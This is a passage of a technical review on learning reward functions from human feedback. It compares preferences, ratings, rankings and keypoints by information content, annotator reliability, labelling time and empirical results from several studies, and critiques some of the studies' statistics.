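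### How sharply a label pins down the reward

Bits measure how many possibilities a label can rule out. For a parameter that can take any value, statisticians use Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label lets us estimate the parameter. It is high if a small change in the parameter would noticeably change the probabilities of the answers. The information from independent labels adds up, and with many labels the standard error of the best estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total.

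For a Bradley-Terry comparison, let $d$ be the difference in return between two clips and $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ the probability that the person picks the first. Let $y$ be 1 if they do and 0 if not. The logarithm of the probability of the observed answer is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so its slope with respect to $d$ is $y-p$. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope over the possible answers:

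$$I(d) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when the clips are equally good and falls towards zero as the answer becomes obvious. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare an obvious pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

But the learner needs to know the reward function, and not just the difference between two particular clips. Suppose the return is $\theta x$, where $x$ is the distance a robot covers in metres and $\theta$ is the unknown value of a metre. Then $d = \theta(x_1-x_0)$, and the information about $\theta$ is

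$$I(\theta) = (x_1-x_0)^2\,p(1-p)$$

Liu and colleagues describe how the squared difference becomes a matrix when there are several features. An informative pair therefore has to differ in the features whose value is unknown, but not so much that everyone gives the same answer.

Now suppose that a person scores each clip, and that the score equals the return plus a constant and a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the return is the error divided by $s^2$, so the information about the return is

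$$I(R) = \frac{s^2}{s^4} = \frac{1}{s^2}$$

It is the same for a terrible clip as for an excellent one. The constant is usually unknown, so it takes two scores to learn about $\theta$. The difference between them has variance $2s^2$, which gives

$$I(\theta) = \frac{(x_1-x_0)^2}{2s^2}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ no longer appears. The table compares the two formats for a true $\theta$ of 1, with $s$ set to 2 for illustration. The person watches two clips in both formats.

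| Difference in distance (m) | Chance of picking the better clip | Entropy of the choice (bits) | Information about $\theta$ from one comparison | Information about $\theta$ from two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 0.17 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.001 | 0.005 | 12.5 |

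The most informative comparison in this example is one that people get right 92% of the time. With 100 such labels, the standard error of $\theta$ is about 0.15, compared with 0.41 for pairs that differ by half a metre. When the clips differ by ten metres, people would give the same answers if a metre were worth half or twice as much, so their choices show almost nothing except that further is better. The answer is most uncertain when the two clips are identical, but it then carries no information about $\theta$.

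Scores keep gaining information as two clips become more different, because the person reports the size of the difference. This advantage is partly an artefact of the normal-error model, which allows scores of any size. A real scale has a top and a bottom, and once two clips are at opposite ends, making them more different adds no information. A scale with only "good" and "bad" loses the advantage entirely. In White and colleagues' loss, such a rating works like a comparison with an imaginary clip on the boundary between the two classes, so it is uninformative about any clip that is obviously good or bad.

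When the model includes the annotator's attention, $\beta$, a comparison's information about $d$ becomes $\beta^2p(1-p)$, which is at most $\beta^2/4$. For a close pair, one comparison by an annotator with a $\beta$ of 2 provides as much information as four by annotators with a $\beta$ of 1. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator a value of $\beta$ and choose both the question and who answers it.

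### Do ratings contain thousands of free comparisons?

Ratings seem to be an efficient way to collect comparisons. If a person sorts 100 clips into four classes of 25, every clip in a higher class beats every clip in a lower one. Each of the six pairs of classes gives 25 × 25 comparisons, so 100 ratings imply 3,750 comparisons. If each comparison were labeled separately, the labels could carry 3,750 bits.

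But 100 four-class ratings carry at most 200 bits, or about 0.05 bits per implied comparison. The comparisons are far from independent. If clip A is rated good, B average and C bad, then A beats B and B beats C, which already implies that A beats C. One wrong rating can also produce many wrong comparisons. If the person accidentally puts one of the best clips in the lowest class, that clip loses 74 implied comparisons, at least 50 of them wrongly. A learner that treated these as 50 separate errors, or as 74 separate pieces of evidence, would be far too confident.

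It is fairer to measure a rating by how many direct comparisons would do the same job. There are about $2^{190}$ ways to sort 100 clips into four classes of 25, so a person who made no mistakes would need at least 190 comparisons to produce the same classes. Fewer than 600 well-chosen comparisons would rank all 100 clips from best to worst, which also orders the 1,200 pairs within classes that the ratings leave open. Each rating therefore does the job of a few well-chosen comparisons at most.

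The rater still watches only 100 clips, whereas 190 comparisons involve 380 viewings. Methods that reuse the ratings in many combinations, such as Kharyal and colleagues' ranking loss, can extract more of the 200 bits but can't add to them.

Rankings involve the same double counting on a smaller scale. A ranking of three clips implies three comparisons but carries at most 2.58 bits. Three independent comparisons have eight possible sets of answers, but a ranking can produce only six of them. The other two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

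| Clips ranked | Implied comparisons | Ceiling (bits) | Ceiling per clip watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.58 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.91 | 1.38 |

### Choosing what to ask

Since a comparison's information depends on the clips, a learner can get by with fewer labels by choosing the clips well. Entropy sampling, a common rule, picks pairs where the current reward model's prediction is closest to 50%, but this can waste labels on clips that are equally good. Disagreement sampling avoids this by training several reward models and picking the pairs on which their predictions differ most.

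Suppose three reward models each give clip A a 50% chance of beating clip B. The label is as uncertain as it can be, but it can't help show which model is right. If the models instead predict 10%, 50% and 90% for another pair, the average is still 50%, but the label now carries 0.35 bits of information about which model is right, compared with zero for the first pair. Shen and colleagues list a rule that maximises this information, called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement).

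Yuan and colleagues compared random, disagreement and entropy sampling, using 100 crowdsourced preferences for each. For disagreement sampling, they collected labels for 20 random pairs, trained their reward models, and collected labels for the 40 pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They then retrained the models and chose another 40 pairs the same way. Entropy sampling followed the same schedule. The scores are on the usual scale and averaged over three training runs.

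| Dataset | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 43 ± 5 | 63 ± 9 | 45 ± 7 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 47 ± 12 | 64 ± 7 | 63 ± 8 |

The maze results are doubtful because the random and entropy scores look like copying errors. Both match, to two decimal places and with the same spreads, scores that the paper reports elsewhere for agents trained on the full set of crowdsourced labels. The agents whose score matches the random one also used a different learning algorithm. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the hopping robot.

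In that experiment, disagreement sampling gained about 20 points, or 3.5 times the standard error. The same method scored 87 with the full 2,000 labels. The result fits the theory, including entropy sampling's poor performance, but it comes from only one dataset. If all three runs shared the same 100 labels, as seems likely, the spread also omits the variation from which pairs were drawn.

Shen and colleagues ran a broader test on reward models for language models, with eight rules for selecting comparisons, two datasets and three models. Two versions of D-optimal design, a classical statistical method, gave the best and most stable results. The method adds up the Fisher information matrices of a batch of comparisons and picks the batch whose total has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible parameter values as small as possible. This favours pairs that differ in many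 ways and where the better answer isn't obvious. Allowing comparisons between answers to different questions also helped considerably.

Carefully choosing which answers to compare doesn't always help. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used labels from AI judges to train language models with up to 7 billion parameters by online direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model directly from comparisons of its own answers, without a separate reward model. Active selection gave little or no improvement over random pairs in how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some runs of the weakest model from collapsing.

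Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already varied enough for random pairs to be informative. The selection rule may also help explain the result. It picked questions on which the model was uncertain, but chose the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. The model already predicts a clear winner in such a pair, so the label may add little information. The experiment tested no other rule, so it is only weak evidence against disagreement sampling or D-optimal design.

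Selecting which pairs to label can also make a judge's biases worse. Suppose an AI judge overrates long answers. In random pairs, the longer answer may be worse about as often as it is better, so the errors partly cancel. A selection rule that favors certain kinds of pairs can upset that balance. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that active selection can expose biases that are balanced in ordinary data, and argues that the selection rule should account for them from the start.

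### Picking the best of many

Another way to get more from each label is to show more than two options. In best-of-$N$ labelling, a person or program picks the best of $N$ options, and the learner receives the winner paired with either a random loser or the worst one. With $N = 2$, this is an ordinary comparison.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that the winner is more consistent when it is the best of a larger number $N$ of answers. If the loser is drawn independently of the winner, and an answer better than 90% of what a language model produces is paired with one better than 50%, the better answer is the winner 64% of the time for $N = 2$, 85% for $N = 4$ and more than 99.9% for $N = 16$. The learned difference in reward grows roughly in proportion to $N$, so it takes a larger error to reverse the order.

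The drawback of a larger $N$ is that middling answers rarely win, so the data contain few comparisons that separate them from bad ones. If the loser is always the worst option, the data increasingly compare only the best answers with the worst as $N$ grows. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful. On artificial data with about 8,000 labels or more, $N = 2$ did at least as well as any larger $N$, and with 131,072 labels it was up to 10 points more accurate than $N = 8$.

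In a test with real prompts, 2,048 labels at $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels at $N = 2$. Both sets of labels carry at most 8,192 bits, since a choice among 16 answers carries up to four bits and a choice between two carries up to one. The equal accuracy is probably partly luck, because training uses only one of the 15 rejected answers for each label at $N = 16$. The labels also came from an existing reward model, which always makes a definite choice, so the result doesn't show that people can choose reliably among 16 answers.

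Best-of-$N$ labelling saves human effort only if people can pick out the best option quickly, as they might with a page of images. With video clips or long answers, they would have to go through every option. If they compare two at a time, each comparison eliminates one option, so finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons. At that rate, the 2,048 labels would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary ones. Pukdee and colleagues write that a knockout tournament needs at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds.

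### Ranking several clips

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best clip, then the best of the rest, and so on. If $R_1$ is the return of the top clip and $R_K$ that of the bottom one, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{R_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{R_j}}$$

If three clips have equal returns, each of their six possible rankings has a probability of 1/6. Rank-breaking, the alternative, splits a ranking into pairs and fits each pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. It would assign a probability of only 1/8 to each ranking and the remaining 1/4 to the two impossible cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

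Choosing which clips to compare is harder with larger groups, because 100 clips can form 4,950 pairs but 3.9 million groups of four. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) uses D-optimal design to choose the groups, and keeps the computation manageable by searching only a random sample of them at each step.

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) tested whether rankings train robots better than pairwise choices do. A simulated arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. In each training round, GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that can interpret images, answered four questions about images from the arm's attempts, either picking the better of two or ranking three, four or five. The table gives average success rates over five runs. For rankings, the first figure is for Plackett-Luce and the second for rank-breaking.

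| Question | Ceiling per round (bits) | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 4 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rank three | 10.3 | 74%, 83% | 40%, 44% | 22%, 36% |
| Rank four | 18.3 | 86%, 84% | 48%, 52% | 41%, 45% |
| Rank five | 27.6 | 81%, 89% | 54%, 47% | 26%, 7% |
| None (simulator's own reward) | – | 86% | 100% | 88% |

A ranking of five can carry nearly seven times as much information as a comparison, but the agents trained on rankings were not clearly better. The results are noisy, with standard errors of up to 22 points, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. Plackett-Luce and rank-breaking didn't differ significantly on any task once Katkuri and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. On the drawer task, agents trained on comparisons already matched those trained on the simulator's own reward, so there was no room for improvement. The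 other two tasks did leave room, but the extra information either wasn't in the rankings or didn't reach the policy.

One possible reason is that longer rankings are less accurate. Katkuri and colleagues chose the images at random, so a group of five often contains some that look almost the same, which the AI model still has to rank. They cite theoretical work in which longer rankings make learning more efficient, but only if the groups are informative. People would also have difficulty ranking similar images, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that rankings are more of a burden for them than comparisons.

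## Are people more reliable when they compare or when they score?

Any two scores imply a comparison and also show the size of the difference. Scores are therefore always the better choice if people make the same mistakes in both formats, but not necessarily otherwise. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on seven everyday judgement tasks, none of which involved reinforcement learning. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, revised the results and extended the theory.

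### Seven tasks in two versions

The researchers recruited 100 people per task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and paid them 20 cents each. Each worker was randomly given one of two versions of the task. In the scoring version, workers estimated a number for each item, such as the percentage of a box that a circle fills. In the comparing version, they saw the same items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number.

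To measure both versions the same way, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had scored higher. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other. The table gives the 2015 error rates and the median time for a whole task.

| Task | Items | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
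|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between US cities | 16 | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 8 | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines for a product | 10 | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 20 | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

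Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks, but most of the gaps are small. With about 50 workers per version and each item in only one pair, chance could easily explain the gaps for ages, distances and spelling, but the gaps for circles and piano notes are too large for that. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and then subtracting.

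### How much noise is too much?

A score can show how far apart two items are, so scores may be more useful than comparisons even if people make more errors when scoring. Shah and colleagues therefore ask which format gives better estimates of the items' true qualities. They model a score as the true quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. In a comparison, the person perceives the difference between two qualities with an error of standard deviation $\sigma$ and picks whichever item seems better. This model of comparisons is the Thurstone model, which is closely related to Bradley-Terry.

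They then derive the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible estimation method in the least favourable case. For $d$ items and $n$ answers spread evenly over them, the average squared error per item is

$$\text{scoring: } \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparing: between } b_\ell\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} \text{ and } b_u\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

The factors $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend on $\sigma$ and on how widely the qualities vary, but not on $d$ or $n$. Doubling the number of answers halves the error in both formats, so once there is enough data for the formulas to hold, collecting more doesn't change which is better. The choice depends on the noise:

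- Comparing is better if $b_u\,\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$, meaning that comparisons are sufficiently less noisy than scores.
- Scoring is better if $b_\ell\,\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$, meaning that they are not.

The two thresholds are so far apart that any realistic case falls between them, where the theorem doesn't determine which method is better. For example, if the qualities lie between −1 and 1 and $\sigma$ is 2, the constants from the 2014 paper guarantee that comparing is better only when $\sigma_c$ is above about 34, and that scoring is better only when $\sigma_c$ is below about 0.02.

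Fisher information gives a much narrower range when there are many answers. With ten items, 900 answers are enough to compare every pair 20 times or score every item 90 times. If $\sigma = 2$, comparing estimates an item's quality relative to the average item with a typical error of 0.17 to 0.20. Scoring has a typical error of 0.30 if $\sigma_c$ is 3, which is worse than comparing, and 0.10 if $\sigma_c$ is 1, which is better. The two formats are equally accurate when $\sigma_c$ is somewhere between 1.7 and 2.0.

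Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values for three of their tasks, using the answers of five randomly chosen workers per version and repeating this 100 times. They rescaled the values to run from −1 to 1.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
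| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Scoring had slightly lower squared error than comparing on the spelling task, where the two formats were about equally noisy. Comparing had lower squared error on the other two tasks and gave the better ranking on all three.

However, the large advantage for city distances is doubtful. A rank correlation of 0.09 means that the estimates put about 46% of pairs in the wrong order. The 2015 paper reports that individual workers' scores misordered only 20% of pairs, and combining five workers' scores should not more than double that rate. The 2014 paper gave the workers' error rate as 46%. The 2015 paper changed that figure to 20% but kept the same estimates, so the estimates may come from the uncorrected data.

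Errors can also build up along a chain of comparisons, a problem that scores avoid. If people compare each of 100 clips only with the next one, the estimated difference between the first and the last is the sum of 99 uncertain differences. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of such a chain grows faster with the number of items than it does when people compare all pairs. Comparing every item with one fixed reference item avoids this problem.

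### Why scores are noisy

Two people may score the same item 6 and 8, and one person may become stricter or more lenient during a session. If someone adds the same amount to every score, this bias cancels out when we compare two of their scores, but not when we compare their score with someone else's. Shah and colleagues' conversion compares consecutive answers from the same worker, which removes constant biases and most slow drift. Their error rates are therefore probably lower than those for ratings pooled from many people to train a reward model.

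Even a perfectly consistent rater can distinguish only a few levels. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments in which people identified simple stimuli one at a time. In one, listeners learned a number for each of several tones. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. However many tones there were, an answer conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, equivalent to sorting the tones into six classes without error.

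| What people judged | Most information per judgement (bits) | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of water | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | 10 |

Across all the stimuli that Miller reviewed, people could convey an average of 2.6 bits per judgement, enough to distinguish about 6.5 classes. A rating from 1 to 10 could carry up to 3.32 bits, so some of its levels would probably add no information. In the pointer experiment, people conveyed no more information when they could answer with any number from 0 to 100 than when they could choose only from the positions actually used.

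People who can identify five high tones, and separately five low ones, can't identify all ten when they are mixed, so the limit isn't simply that neighbouring stimuli are too similar. If the same is true of robot clips, a rater who can distinguish several levels of poor walking may distinguish fewer of them once the clips also include good walking. This is only an analogy, since Miller's subjects identified simple stimuli and did not judge quality.

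Miller lists three ways around the limit: make relative judgements instead of absolute ones, judge several attributes, or make several judgements in a row. Listeners who rated tones on six attributes conveyed 7.2 bits, equivalent to about 150 classes, although people judge each attribute less accurately when there are more of them. Separate ratings for a robot's speed, posture and stride might therefore convey more information than a single overall grade.

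### Is comparing faster?

Workers in Shah and colleagues' study finished every task faster when comparing than when scoring, often in little more than half the time. In White and colleagues' study of Rating-based RL, however, participants were faster at rating. They gave about 14.0 ratings per minute but 8.7 preferences, so each preference took about 61% longer.

The two studies conflict mostly because Shah and colleagues timed whole tasks, while White and colleagues counted answers. Someone who sees each item once gives half as many answers when comparing as when scoring. In Shah and colleagues' study, workers took 70 seconds to estimate the ages in the ten photographs, or 7 seconds per answer, and 31 seconds to compare five pairs, or about 6 seconds per answer. In White and colleagues' study, each preference required watching two clips, so 8.7 preferences involved watching 17.4 clips. The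 table shows how long comparing took in each study as a multiple of the time for scoring, assuming Shah and colleagues' workers saw each item in only one pair.

| Study | Time per item seen | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, seven tasks | 0.44 to 0.73 | 0.89 to 1.47 |
| White and colleagues | 0.81 | 1.61 |

In both studies, people got through more items per minute when comparing, although a single comparison took longer than a single score in White and colleagues' study and in five of Shah and colleagues' seven tasks.

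Comparing still looks less favourable for robot clips, partly because a video takes time to play. White and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. A rating took 4.3 seconds on average and a preference took 6.9, and the 2.6-second difference is only slightly more than the time needed to play another clip. With longer clips, viewing would take up more of the total time, so a preference could take nearly twice as long as a rating. Kharyal and colleagues had people rate clips of 200 steps because 50 steps were too few to judge the behaviour.

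The scoring tasks also differed. Many of Shah and colleagues' workers had to give a precise number, such as a distance or a frequency, while White and colleagues' raters only chose between two classes. A preference took more than twice as long as a rating on the simulated cheetah, where the clips in a pair often looked very similar. Someone comparing two similar clips has to look for a difference, whereas a rater can call both bad.

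When people's time is fixed, information per minute matters more than either count. If 80% of two-class ratings are correct and both classes are equally likely, preferences would have to be correct about 87% of the time to convey as much information per minute at the speeds White and colleagues reported. Yuan and colleagues write that scoring can be less demanding than comparing, but also that crowdsourcing tends to favour comparisons. Both statements can be true, since people may find scoring easy but still do it inconsistently.

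### Treating every label as a noisy choice

A learner that combines several kinds of feedback needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each label as a choice from a set of options, which the person may not have seen listed. A "grounding function" $\psi$ translates each option into behaviour, so that the reward function can evaluate it. Write $C$ for the set of options and $r$ for the total reward of the behaviour. The probability that the person chooses option $c^*$ is then

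$$P(c^*) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always chooses the option with the highest reward. Each kind of feedback can have its own $\beta$. If the labels are independent given the reward, the learner multiplies their probabilities.

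For a preference, the options are the two clips themselves, so the formula is Bradley-Terry with $\beta$ added. Switching a robot off is less obviously a comparison. The person can press the button, which keeps the robot where it is, or do nothing, which lets it continue as planned. Someone who presses the button has in effect compared those two futures.

Jeon and colleagues treat praise and punishment as a comparison too, because people tend to judge a robot relative to what they expected of it. Praise means the robot's behaviour was better than expected, and punishment means the expected behaviour would have been better. This is one possible explanation of drift. For example, if a clip has a return of 3 and $\beta$ is 1, a person who expects a return of 1 will praise the clip 88% of the time. Once the agent has improved and the person expects 5, they will praise the same clip only 12% of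 the time.

Ratings with several levels fit the formula less well. In their study of several feedback types, Metz and colleagues define the options as the clip paired with each possible score, and the grounding function maps all of these back to the same clip. If we apply the formula directly, every score has the same reward and is equally likely, so we learn nothing about the clip from the rating. A further rule, such as White and colleagues' class boundaries, has to link high scores to high returns.

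Keypoints don't fit well either. Jeon and colleagues imagine a similar label, "credit assignment", in which a person picks the stretch with the highest reward from all the stretches of a given length in a clip. A learner could infer something about the reward from that choice. But Yuan and colleagues' keypoints can mark bad moments as well as good ones, so a learner can't assume that the marked steps have a high reward.

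### What if the learner misjudges the noise?

Researchers often set $\beta$ to the same value for every kind of feedback, or leave it out, which is the same as setting it to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that overestimating people's reliability does much more harm than underestimating it. The study tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but not ratings.

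Suppose a learner considers two reward functions equally likely. The true one gives clip A a return 1 higher than clip B, and the false one gives B the return 1 higher. The person's actual $\beta$ is 0.5, so they choose A only 62% of the time. If they choose B, the odds shift towards the false reward by a factor of $e^{\hat\beta}$, where $\hat\beta$ is the learner's estimate of $\beta$:

| Learner's estimate of $\beta$ | Odds in favour of the false reward after one mistake |
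|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 |

A learner that sets $\hat\beta$ too low gives good answers too little weight, but it can still reach the right conclusion if it gets more of them. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a best fit to the answers whatever $\hat\beta$ is. When the person makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as $\hat\beta$ rises.

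In simulated grid worlds, the researchers estimated $\beta$ by asking simulated people for feedback on four known reward functions, five times each. The learner then had to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, the estimated $\beta$ gave much better results than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true value. Estimating $\beta$ also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when they were over-optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

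The value of $\beta$ also affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when simulated people were very reliable, but less informative when the people were unreliable, even with the same $\beta$ for both kinds of feedback. In a study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Estimating $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations and made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating it helped most when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

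A wrong $\beta$ matters less for a neural network that learns from preferences alone. The formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so the network can compensate by scaling all its rewards up or down, which doesn't change the best policy. A penalty on large parameters may limit this scaling. The problem is harder to avoid when one network learns from both preferences and ratings, because a single change of scale can't correct two different errors. If the learner overestimates the reliability of the ratings, it gives them too much influence.

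Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers in each format on items whose true values are known and measuring the noise. The same answers could be used to estimate $\beta$. People's reliability may also change as they work, and Metz and colleagues include the annotator's knowledge and exhaustion in their formal description of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much time and effort each kind of feedback takes.

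### How reliable are keypoint labels?

There appear to be no published measurements of how long keypoint marking takes or how closely annotators agree on the marks. Yuan and colleagues report 98% agreement with experts, but for comparisons. The closest evidence is from Cabi and colleagues' progress curves, where annotators largely agreed on which of two frames was better. However, they were judging progress, not whether a particular frame was important.

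Agreement on keypoints would also be harder to measure than agreement on preferences, because two people may mark the same turn a few frames apart. Suppose each person marks three frames in a 200-frame clip, and marks within ten frames of each other count as a match. One person's marks then cover up to 63 frames, so a mark placed at random would match almost a third of the time. Any measurement would need to subtract this chance agreement and allow for annotators who mark different numbers of frames.

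## Which kind of feedback has trained better agents in direct tests?

In most direct tests, agents trained on ratings have done as well as or better than agents trained on preferences. However, computer programs supplied nearly all the labels, and the one study in which the same people used both formats had only 20 participants. The choice of loss function also had a large effect, sometimes larger than that of choosing between ratings and preferences. Nobody appears to have compared keypoint labels with either.

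### The same people, both formats

In White and colleagues' user study, seven people trained the cheetah, seven trained a swimmer and six trained the one-legged hopper. Everyone used each format for 30 minutes, in random order, with a ten-minute break between them. The agent learned during the session and then kept training without new labels until it had taken 4 million steps.

Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on preferences on the cheetah task and better on the swimmer task, as measured by the simulator's own reward, which the agents never received. Both formats had two options, so a finer scale can't explain the advantage. It could come from judging clips one at a time, from the loss function, or from the number of labels, since people gave about 421 ratings but only 261 preferences in half an hour.

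On the cheetah, one participant's ratings produced an agent with a final score below −10, while all the other agents finished above zero and usually above 20. White and colleagues suspected that some participants had not understood the task, so they also analyzed the top three separately. Among those three, ratings clearly produced better agents on both robots.

Picking the top three after seeing the results favours whichever method has more variable scores. Suppose two methods both average 20 points over seven people, with standard deviations of 20 and 10. The top three would average about 36 with the first method and 28 with the second, although neither method is better. The very poor result on the cheetah suggests that scores did vary more with ratings.

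Two further results favour ratings but depend on the researchers themselves. One of the researchers trained the cheetah and the swimmer with both formats, with a single run each, and got better agents from ratings. The simulator's reward does not describe the hopper's backflip, so the researchers watched videos of the best agents. Both formats had taught the backflip, but the researchers thought the one learned from ratings looked more like what they had wanted.

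In the questionnaire, participants found comparing more demanding and discouraging than rating, and felt they had done better when rating. Yet they liked the two formats equally. One person preferred comparing because it was more of a challenge.

### How many classes should a rating have?

One of the researchers rated cheetah clips on scales with 2 to 8 classes, with three training runs for each scale. Scales with 3 to 7 classes worked better than those with 2 or 8. The poor result with 8 fits Miller's estimate that people can distinguish about 6.5 classes on average, but the ratings came from one person who knew the experiment's purpose.

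In simulations, the best number of rating classes depended on the task. White and colleagues had a program label clips of a two-legged walker (1,000 labels) and a four-legged robot (2,000 labels), and trained ten agents per condition. On the walker, more classes worked better, and ratings beat preferences with 5 or 6 classes. On the four-legged robot, ratings beat preferences with 2 or 3 classes, and adding more made the agents worse. They report no number of classes with which ratings beat preferences on both tasks, so someone who had to choose in advance could easily have chosen badly.

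The placement of the boundaries may explain this. The program divided the range of possible returns into equal intervals, which the researchers suspect suited the four-legged robot poorly. The loss function also matters. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, Kharyal and colleagues found that Rating-based RL was sensitive to the number of classes, while their own method, R4, was not.

### Ratings against three preference methods

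Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 against Rating-based RL and three methods that learn from preferences: PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. A program computed all the labels from the true reward, and the researchers trained five agents per task with each method. The table gives the average final scores, where higher is better.

| Task | R4 (ratings) | Rating-based RL (ratings) | PEBBLE (preferences) | SURF (preferences) | QPA (preferences) |
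|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Two-legged robot, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 outperformed all three preference methods on every task. But Rating-based RL, which also learned from ratings, did worse than all three on two tasks and better than all three on two others. On the walking task, its score was less than a third of PEBBLE's, although White and colleagues had found that it outperformed a preference method on a similar walker. These results are stronger evidence about R4 as a whole than about ratings in general.

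Unlike the other methods, R4 also collects more labels early in training than later, and takes a third of its clips from the recent attempts with the highest predicted returns. The researchers removed these features on three tasks, and R4 did about as well without them on two. The preference methods did no better, and sometimes worse, with R4's labelling schedule, so they use their own schedules in the main comparison.

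The reported significance tests overstate the evidence. Kharyal and colleagues write that R4 learned significantly faster than every rival on three tasks, but their tables meet their own threshold (p < 0.0125) only for the humanoid. They also report significantly higher final scores on four tasks. On the walking task, R4 scored 737 (standard deviation 173) and QPA scored 627 (standard deviation 199). With five agents each, the p-value should be about 0.4, but the paper reports 0.005. The reported value would fit about 50 independent results per method, so the test presumably counted several evaluations of each agent as separate results. Still, R4's lead over the preference methods on all six tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

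### Same labels, different loss

Some experiments change only how the learner uses the labels. In their offline tests, Kharyal and colleagues recorded an agent while it trained on the true reward, and a program sorted the recordings by return into four or six rating classes. R4 and Rating-based RL then learned from the same ratings.

The researchers also recruited eight people, who rated clips of the reaching arm, a hopping robot or both, and used 100 ratings per person and task. The participants chose their own scales of 4 to 12 classes, and some used a class only once. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. These differences may reflect qualities that the true reward misses, or inconsistent rating.

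| Task | Who rated | R4 | Rating-based RL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | Program | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.04 |
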